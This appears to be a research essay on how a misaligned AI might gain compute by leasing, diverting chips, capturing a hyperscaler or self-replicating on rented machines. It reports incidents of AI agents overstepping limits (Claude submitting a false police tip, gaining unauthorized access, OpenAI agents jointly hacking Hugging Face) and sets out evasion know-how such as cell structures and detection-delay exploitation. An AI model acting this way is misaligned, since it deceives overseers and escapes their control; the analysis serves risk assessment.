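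Buyers from outside the technology industry are trying something similar. The investment firm Coatue Management started a company called Next Frontier to buy land near large power sources and turn it into data center sites. Its first reported major project, with the developer Fluidstack, is a 430-megawatt campus in Indiana, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *Built megawatts are setting the pace for AI*. High-risk bonds worth $5.7 billion cover part of the cost. A new company with enough money can evidently get a site with good access to power, but this one had to persuade bond investors to lend it billions, and they would want to know who was borrowing.

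### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, SpaceX's 300-megawatt data center in Memphis, is the strongest evidence that a buyer can legally skip the queue. Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, 2026, and expected to have access to the site's more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month, according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of computing, said Claude models would start running there within days, Techopedia reports.

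Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By then the deal also included part of Colossus II, a newer SpaceX site, and covered about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of both companies' securities filings. The price comes to about $5.30 per GPU per hour. If every GPU costs the same, Anthropic pays about $850 million a month for Colossus 1.

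At that price, a gigawatt would cost about $2.8 billion a month, 40 percent more than the $2 billion implied by the estimate from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. An AI with $50 billion could rent a gigawatt for about 18 months instead of 25, so it would have to start earning money from the chips sooner.

SpaceX had an unusual reason to lease out the whole site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers, partly because signals took too long to travel between them and partly because the chips did not match. These problems matter most for training a large model, when chips constantly exchange results. They matter much less for answering users' questions, which is what Brown said Anthropic would do there, because a single site can handle each request.

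An AI that took over a holder might run into the same trouble as SpaceX. It could control several sites but be unable to combine them to train one large successor, though it could still run many copies of itself on them.

The two companies have since expanded the deal several times. The table compares the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October, as Cape Fear Advisors report them.

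| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give 90 days' notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, under two agreements |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic expected to have all of this capacity in December. If the price per megawatt has stayed the same, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.1 gigawatts, though the true figure could be considerably lower because newer chips may cost more to rent per megawatt. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have obtained roughly a gigawatt from one landlord in about seven months, while a newcomer building a gigawatt with its own gas supply would wait three to five years.

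Google, like Anthropic, rents computing power from SpaceX. It pays $920 million a month and can end the contract on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). SpaceX plans to sign similar contracts with other firms, according to Verdict.

These leases are strong evidence against the claim that outsiders can't pay to skip the queue, but they don't refute it, because both known tenants were already among the world's largest users of AI chips. SpaceX also told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". An unknown company would have to offer SpaceX something those customers could not, most likely a higher price.

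The speed also depended on the machines already being there, because a company that contracts for capacity that hasn't been built still has to wait for delivery. Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, for example, will start to deliver only in 2027.

### Chip allocations and illegal diversion

Chips are the easiest equipment to move, so sellers and governments try to control who gets them. A US criminal case gives some idea of how a supplier decides. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China in violation of export controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the servers' American manufacturer had an internal process for approving each allocation. The defendants allegedly had to convince the manufacturer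 that the buyer, a Southeast Asian company, would use the servers itself.

The allocation was therefore for a named user, and the buyer had no right to pass it on. An AI that secretly controlled a real hyperscaler would not face that obstacle, because the hyperscaler would remain the approved user. It would also have an advantage under export rules. The US Commerce Department has said it will require licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries but will exempt companies headquartered in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

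Suppliers have much less control after delivery. Nvidia says it can't see where hardware goes once it has left authorized channels (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). If the charges are true, the buyer's executives helped send the servers elsewhere, and the manufacturer could not stop them. This supports the premise that whoever controls a company can use what it holds, at least for equipment small enough to ship.

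Although large for a crime, the amounts were small compared with what a hyperscaler buys. The Department of Justice alleges that the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At Epoch AI's price of $44 billion for a gigawatt of servers, $2.5 billion would buy enough to use about 57 megawatts, less than a fifth of Colossus 1's power. The same money would have rented all of Colossus 1 for about three months.

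The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), so about 29 months passed before the arrests. The manufacturer did an audit in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected what were supposed to be the stored servers in December. Even if the audit made someone suspicious, the scheme had already run for almost two years. One case can't establish a typical detection rate, and undetected schemes don't appear in court records.

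An AI might not be able to do the same without human help. One defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the server maker Super Micro and sat on its board. AsiaOne reports that Super Micro is widely believed to be the manufacturer in the indictment, although prosecutors have not charged the company. The alleged scheme involved a senior insider at the supplier, cooperative executives at the buyer, and brokers with customers waiting. Recruiting people like these would take an AI time, and any of them could report the AI.

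The case is still open. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Patel reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. EconoTimes describes five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment, including this one, so investigators are looking for diversion.

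### Could a rich AI get the same things by contract?

A misaligned AI could probably rent computing capacity that is already running, if it acted through a company that landlords trusted. Under the June terms, SpaceX could not have ended the lease for about six months. A tenant with all of Colossus 1 for that time would get 0.15 gigawatt-years of computing for about $5 billion. A rogue deployment using 5 percent of a one-gigawatt campus would need three years to get as much, and at a detection rate of 5 percent a month, it would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting that long. Openly seizing the whole campus would yield the same amount in less than two months, if nobody cut the power first.

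For other places in the queue, a contract is a weaker substitute for taking over the company that holds them. An outsider can buy a turbine from a failed project or rent a building that already has power, but it may not find either one where and when it needs it. Grid connections come only with their sites. Future chip allocations seem the hardest to buy, because the seller chooses its customers and may ask who will use the chips. An AI that captured a hyperscaler would get all of these together, often at the same campus.

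A common objection to an AI simply paying for capacity is that large deals draw scrutiny to the buyer. Elon Musk said he approved the Colossus lease only after spending time with Anthropic's senior leaders to learn how they make sure Claude is good for people, according to PixelMind AI's *Anthropic Taps SpaceX's Colossus 1 for 220,000 GPUs and Eyes Orbital Compute*. The lease's price became public within two weeks, and SEC staff were asking SpaceX about the contracts before the end of the month. Alphabet needed regulatory approval to buy Intersect, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alphabet To Buy Clean Energy Developer Intersect For $4.75 Billion*. A company with no history, no known managers and $850 million a month to spend would attract questions from many parties.

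The reply is strong against a newly created front company but weaker against an established one. SEC staff wanted to know whether SpaceX depended on Anthropic so heavily that it should publish the contracts, not whether a human was really in charge of the tenant. The price became public because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a private landlord might never have disclosed it. Landlords also have a financial reason not to look too closely. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A landlord that relies on one tenant for a third of its income would be slow to evict it over vague suspicions.

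Scrutiny therefore gives an AI a reason to work through a company with a good reputation, whether or not it owns chips. If the AI could influence the purchasing decisions of a respected and wealthy company, it could use that company's money and reputation to lease capacity that is already running. The landlord would consent to the lease and collect the rent, but the company would not know what it was paying for. The AI would still have to hide its influence from the company's managers, who would see the bills and expect something in return.

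## What would an AI have to control in order to capture a holder?

An AI could gain something from a company without controlling all of it. The lowest degree of capture is using some of the company's computers without permission. A higher degree is influencing decisions the company has delegated to AI, such as which jobs run on which machines, where to add capacity and what to buy. The highest degree is controlling the company itself, through its leaders or through the systems that carry out their orders.

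Google's chips are equivalent to about 5 million H100s and need about 5.5 gigawatts. For comparison, a tenant renting all of Colossus 1 for six months gets 0.15 gigawatt-years of computing.

### Using a company's computers without permission

A rogue deployment inside a holder would have computing capacity immediately. One in every thousand of Google's AI chips would give it 5,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 5.5 megawatts. Renting that much at the Colossus 1 price would cost about $15 million a month, a tiny amount for a hyperscaler. The deployment would need 27 years to do as much computing as the tenant of Colossus 1 can do in six months.

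The AI would not need anyone's agreement, but it would need technicians, engineers and power suppliers to carry on as usual, which they would do only as long as they noticed nothing. It would also gain no places in the queue for new chips, so its share of the world's chips would shrink.

The best evidence on whether AI agents could do this is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes to reason before it answers. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each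 company, agreed with each on which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary, the skills an AI would most need to capture a holder in secret.

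The evidence on motive was also mixed. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Overstepping, as METR counts it, includes using resources an agent was not meant to use. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This matters for capture because an agent that takes extra machines to finish an assignment has little use for them afterwards, while an AI with lasting goals of its own would try to keep them.

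As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many real cases of harmful behavior, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and found weaknesses in the monitoring, but METR concluded that the models of the time would have found these very hard to exploit.

METR found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

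By METR's own account, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymize confidential details, and METR disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These arrangements would tend to remove bad news, so they weaken METR's reassuring findings more than its worrying ones.

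The study also covered only part of the world's capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own about as much AI computing power as Google and Meta, did not take part.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026. An incident at OpenAI has since given that forecast some support. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to communicate and coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Together they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI for six days and published their account as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’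 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hundreds of agents cooperating for days without permission is much closer to a rogue deployment than one agent cheating on a task. However, the incident does not show that the agents could have kept a large block of computers once the owner tried to take it back.

### Why the later reviews found the risk low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose little risk of this kind, partly on the grounds that they probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It adds that safeguards would probably limit the damage from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in some situations. If a model did have severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards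 would prevent a catastrophe.

The argument about capture assumes that a misaligned AI exists. Evidence that misalignment is rare makes capture less likely, but it doesn't affect how well a misaligned AI would do if there were one. Only the claims about covert capabilities and safeguards are relevant to that.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

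Jurkovic and colleagues' review was lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it made no redactions. If they are right that limited capabilities are the main protection, that protection will shrink as models improve unless safeguards improve too.

Better measurements may be slow to come. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control or seize it. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, was writing in a personal capacity.

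### Influencing decisions that a company leaves to AI

A company that delegates decisions to an AI can either have it advise, meaning nothing changes until a person acts on its suggestion, or have it decide, meaning its choice takes effect unless a person steps in.

Google's data centers first used AI to recommend cooling settings, which operators then applied, in 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a later system that adjusted the cooling directly. Operators supervised it and could take back control at any time. The system had authority over a physical part of the data center, but not over who used the computers.

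Scheduling is more relevant to capture, because a scheduler determines which jobs get which machines. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that writes and tests algorithms, found a better rule for fitting jobs onto Google's computers. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, which leaves that processing capacity idle. Google DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the new rule reduces this waste, recovering an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

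AlphaEvolve acted as an adviser, producing ordinary code that engineers could read and that Google chose to adopt. But once adopted, a scheduling rule governs a vast number of decisions that nobody reviews one by one, so a single approval covers them all. If the 0.7 percent applied equally to Google's AI chips, it would equal 35,000 H100-equivalents and about 38 megawatts, seven times as much as the small rogue deployment above. An AI that could direct all of this to its own work would need about four years to get as much computing as Colossus 1 provides in six months. The real rule gives the recovered capacity to Google's own jobs, so an AI would still have to get its work accepted as one of them.

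AI agents also do a growing share of the research that uses the chips. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

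These figures measure the AI's skill rather than its authority, because OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks and assigned them to it. Of these tasks, monitoring training runs comes closest to deciding how computing capacity is used. A large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the people who decide whether to continue it rely on the AI monitoring it for much of their information.

OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At the Colossus 1 price, that would rent about 19 GPUs around the clock. The researcher probably used fewer, because list prices include OpenAI's profit. Even so, a thousand such researchers could keep many thousands of GPUs busy with approved AI work, and a small rogue deployment would not stand out by its size alone.

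Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has pointed out that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this and several other items on Calvin's list were ordinary business. Leading a task could mean anything from drafting a plan for a person to approve to choosing which experiments run on the company's chips. Choosing the experiments would be much more useful to a misaligned AI.

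METR has looked into this with much better access than it had for its October review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

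None of these documented cases involves an AI choosing what a holder buys. If an AI could steer 1 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing power in 2026, it would direct $500 million, enough to rent Colossus 1 for about 18 days. A lease like that could start within weeks, but a turbine ordered from GE Vernova would not arrive until 2031, even if the AI influenced the order. The AI would also need managers to approve the spending, accountants to pay the bills and suppliers to deliver.

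People probably check large purchases most carefully. A manager who accepts nearly all of an AI's suggestions without a second look may still question one that costs $500 million. The AI would therefore have the most influence over small, frequent decisions such as scheduling, but turbines, grid connections and chip allocations depend on a few very large ones. This makes it hard to gain new queue positions through delegated decisions alone. Redirecting positions that the company already has might be easier, because the money is already committed. For example, an AI that planned capacity could recommend sending a delivery of chips to one campus rather than another.

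Influencing a company's decision to buy computing power also doesn't give an AI the use of it. If an AI persuaded Google to buy twice as many chips, Google would use them for its own products. The AI would benefit only if it could also run its own work on them without authorization. Having both influence and unauthorized use would be far more valuable than having either alone, because a rogue deployment that could influence planning could grow along with the company instead of being limited to the computing power it finds.

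### Controlling the company itself

This degree of capture is argued, not observed, and the detailed accounts of how an AI might control a large company are fictional scenarios.

In these arguments, an AI could capture a holder in two main ways. It could control the leaders by persuading, bribing or blackmailing them. Or it could control the systems the company acts through, such as those that make payments, grant access and pass on instructions. The leaders might then go on giving orders without realizing that the company was no longer carrying them out.

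An AI with all of Google's chips and the power to run them would get as much computing in about 10 days as Colossus 1 supplies in six months. It would also have Google's queue positions. But it could not use all of this capacity without revealing itself, because Google's cloud customers would complain within minutes if their machines stopped.

Nobody knows how long it would take to gain such control. An AI could not realistically buy it at the largest companies, since $50 billion would pay for only a small part of any hyperscaler. At Meta, buying shares would not work at any price, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. But his majority also lets him commit the company alone, much as Elon Musk committed SpaceX to the Colossus 1 lease. An AI that gained decisive influence over one such person might get hundreds of megawatts within weeks, if the order looked like a sensible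 business decision.

A smaller holder might be an easier target. A company with a single 300-megawatt campus has fewer executives and security staff, and perhaps only one or two large customers. An AI that controlled it would have less than 6 percent of Google's capacity, but more than 50 times that of the small rogue deployment.

The case for this degree becomes stronger as companies leave more work to AI. Executives can't inspect thousands of machines or read every contract, so they act on summaries, which are increasingly written by AI. The case against it is that a large company has many people whose job is to question unusual orders, including directors, auditors, lawyers and lenders. An AI would have to deceive or win over enough of them for long enough, and METR found that stealth and anticipating adversaries were among AI agents' weakest skills in early 2026.

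### Could people simply cut the power?

The main objection to capture is that people control the physical sites. Technicians replace failed parts and keep the cooling running. A utility can disconnect a campus, and a gas company can shut off the fuel to its turbines. Chipmakers and turbine makers can stop deliveries, and police can enter the buildings. An AI that had openly seized a gigawatt campus could lose it in an afternoon, and the company's queue positions would be worthless once suppliers refused to deal with the company.

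Concentrated ownership strengthens this objection. It makes the hyperscalers attractive targets, but it would also let a government monitor most of the world's AI chips by watching five companies, all headquartered in the United States. That would be far easier than watching ten thousand small owners.

Some of this watching has begun. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A US Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on September 30, entitled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", at which METR's president, Chris Painter, testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

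There is also evidence that a company can act quickly once it sees a problem. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models practice attacking computer systems. It found cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. It has since added software that looks for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

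Cutting power to a gigawatt of data centers would cost about $65 million a day, based on the revenue that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. A company with proof of a takeover would accept that loss immediately, but one with only a suspicion would probably investigate first, while the AI kept running. A hyperscaler's chips are also spread over many sites, so cutting off one campus would leave the others running. If the AI controlled the company's leaders, they would not order a shutdown, and local staff, utilities or officials would have to act against the company's apparent wishes.

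### How long does it take to notice?

The main reply to this objection is that people can't cut the power until they notice something is wrong. Incidents at Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how long noticing can take.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in tests and in the company's own use of the model (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic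 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on October 7. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Fortune reports that the company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

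Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
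|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| The earliest of three similar incidents | April 2026 | Late July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to police | July 18, 2026 | Police learned of it on October 7, 2026 | 81 days |

Delays like these would greatly help an AI that was already using a holder's computers. In 81 days, a rogue deployment with 50 megawatts would get about 0.011 gigawatt-years, as much as Colossus 1 supplies in two weeks. Even a seven-month delay would be far too short for an AI waiting for turbines due in two years.

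The comparison could understate or overstate how long an AI could divert computing power unnoticed. According to Anthropic, the models in the cybersecurity incidents kept to the exercises they had been given, never coordinated with other agents and never tried to hide evidence. Anthropic took months to find their actions even though nobody was concealing them, so an AI that hid its actions might last longer. But each incident was brief and cost Anthropic almost nothing. A diversion of 50 megawatts would go on for weeks, take machines away from people who wanted them and show up in the accounts. Somebody would probably ask about it long before 81 days had passed, unless the AI also influenced the scheduling or the accounts.

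Detecting AI misbehavior already depends heavily on AI, as Anthropic's search for further incidents shows. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case, which came to light only when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have done this unaided, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take one person more than 75 working years. But Anthropic was relying on one copy of Claude to report the misbehavior of others, and if the reviewing model had shared a hidden goal with the models it was reviewing, it would have had a reason to leave something out.

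## How much could an AI gather on its own?

Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because its models ran on systems it controlled. If an AI ran on machines rented elsewhere under another name, its developer would have no transcripts to search. This is one advantage for the AI of independent accumulation, which means building up capacity piece by piece without taking over a company that already holds it. Another is that cloud companies rent small amounts of computing by the hour, so the AI could start without waiting for turbines or a grid connection.

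### The 2024 debate

AI safety researchers argued about how much an AI could gather on its own in 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2024) began the discussion on May 31 by warning, in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, that the subject was getting too little attention. An AI capable of autonomous replication and adaptation could copy itself to new computers, pay for them and adjust to attempts to stop it. Segerie wanted a nonproliferation treaty and thought a point of no return was approaching.

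Hjalmar Wijk, who worked at METR, made the best case in the discussion that such an AI could survive. Wijk assumed the AI already had money. It would then have to get GPUs, set up and maintain any it didn't rent from a cloud company, and keep the police or anyone else from finding it and shutting it down.

Wijk thought nobody could realistically stop a misaligned AI from getting GPUs. Many untracked chips, including gaming cards and data center chips such as the H100, are spread around the world. In 2024, many sellers and landlords asked for very little identification. Another participant had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check. Where the AI needed a person, it could use human recruits or front companies. Even if the United States and its allies restricted sales, it could turn to countries with looser rules.

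Evading the police would take more skill. Wijk imagined the AI operating as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and noted that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely. At a detection rate of 5 percent a month, a single rogue deployment has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year. If 100 cells each faced that rate independently, about 54 would survive the year, and the chance of losing all of them would be negligible. But the cells would be copies of one AI with similar habits, so investigators who found one might learn how to find the others.

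But Wijk claimed only that AIs of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk did not expect them to get 5 percent of all GPUs or to match a well-resourced lawful company. The world could probably deny them most of the chip supply, and their position would worsen as manufacturers took more care over who received newer and better chips.

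Another participant thought even this overstated the threat, because AIs living at the fringes of society would constantly have to evade people trying to shut them down. They would also be trying to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, but with far less computing power. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police too. The participant worried more about AIs subverting important human institutions, which is much closer to capture.

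### Running one large model on rented machines

A large AI model does not fit on one ordinary machine, so an AI running on scattered machines would have to split itself across them. Wijk roughly estimated how well that would work for a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which take up 10 terabytes at one byte each.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640. Twenty such machines have 12.8 terabytes, enough for the model and some working data. Each machine holds a twentieth of the model, does its part of the calculation, and passes the result to the next.

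The model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. For each token, a machine passes on a list of 32,768 numbers. At one byte each, that is about 32 kilobytes.
2. The link between two machines carries 1 gigabyte a second. Dividing that by 32 kilobytes gives about 30,000 tokens a second. Adding machines does not lower this limit, because each link carries each token only once and all the machines work at the same time on different tokens.
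3. Links rarely run at full speed, so Wijk halved the figure to 15,000.
4. The model needs about two operations for every parameter it uses. Wijk assumed that it uses a quarter of its parameters for any one token, which makes 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion for each of the 20 machines.
5. At 15,000 tokens a second, each machine does 3.75 quadrillion operations a second. Wijk put that at 20 to 25 percent of what eight H100s can do.

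The chips would therefore spend more than three quarters of their time waiting for data, but the model would run. Wijk called the link speed borderline and thought it would probably work. The chips would be idle for even more of the time if the model used a smaller share of its parameters. If it used a sixteenth instead of a quarter, the link would still allow only 15,000 tokens a second, and the chips would be busy about 6 percent of the time.

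If each copy of the AI read and wrote 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens a second would keep 300 copies working at once. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the cloud price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the 160 chips would cost $400 to $640 an hour, or roughly $1.30 to $2.10 per copy. An AI that could do work worth more than about $2 an hour per copy could pay the rent and use the surplus to expand.

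It might struggle to earn even that. Its customers would have to trust an unknown seller, and lawful companies would offer similar work from data centers whose much faster links leave chips idle less of the time. Competition could push the price of AI labor below what an AI running on scattered chips needs to break even.

Newer hardware makes the estimate look pessimistic. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five machines with eight chips each could hold the same 10-terabyte model. Gaming cards would be much less convenient, because the model would need more than 400 of the 24-gigabyte cards Wijk mentioned. Untracked gaming chips are therefore mainly useful for running smaller models.

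### Could an AI do this by itself?

In 2024 this was mostly a question about future models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives some idea of how quickly that changed. The institute tested models on 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

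The tasks included passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did best at getting money and computing power, the steps that matter most for renting. They did worse at copying themselves to new machines and keeping their access.

The institute still thought an AI was unlikely to succeed in the real world, because it would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and it had a 60 percent chance at each, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. An AI that could try repeatedly would do better, but each failure might alert someone. The institute had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

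Evidence from 2026 suggests that the later steps have become easier. In laboratory tests, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research showed that AI agents could break into other machines and install working copies of a model without human help. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent of the attempts it did not refuse, compared with 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both were copying a smaller, freely downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights, the files that hold a model's parameters.

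The experiment is weaker evidence that an AI could steal a lot of computing power. The target machines had simple flaws and none of the usual defenses, and the researchers told the agents where the machines were. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding suitable targets, since few servers reachable from the internet have GPUs with enough memory. A leading company's model would first have to get its own weights out of the company, and would need much more hardware than the small model in the experiment.

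In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. Their October review of 19 studies rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two relevant studies have conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers only AI systems available up to mid-2025, so we can infer little from it about the models that did best in the Palisade experiment.

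Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers may never get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities, because nobody can responsibly run the necessary tests. Testing whether an AI could survive on the open internet, for example, would mean releasing one. Laboratory results will probably remain the best evidence until there is a real incident. They are stronger evidence for Wijk's view that an AI could get started than for any claim about how large it could grow.

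### Who checks the customers?

Wijk's case also depended on sellers and cloud companies asking few questions. The Commerce Department had already proposed, in January 2024, that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but the March 2025 version of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer drafted in January 2026 would require similar checks to find out whether certain foreign entities were training AI in American data centers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). There would have been less reason for the bill if the Commerce Department's rule had taken effect.

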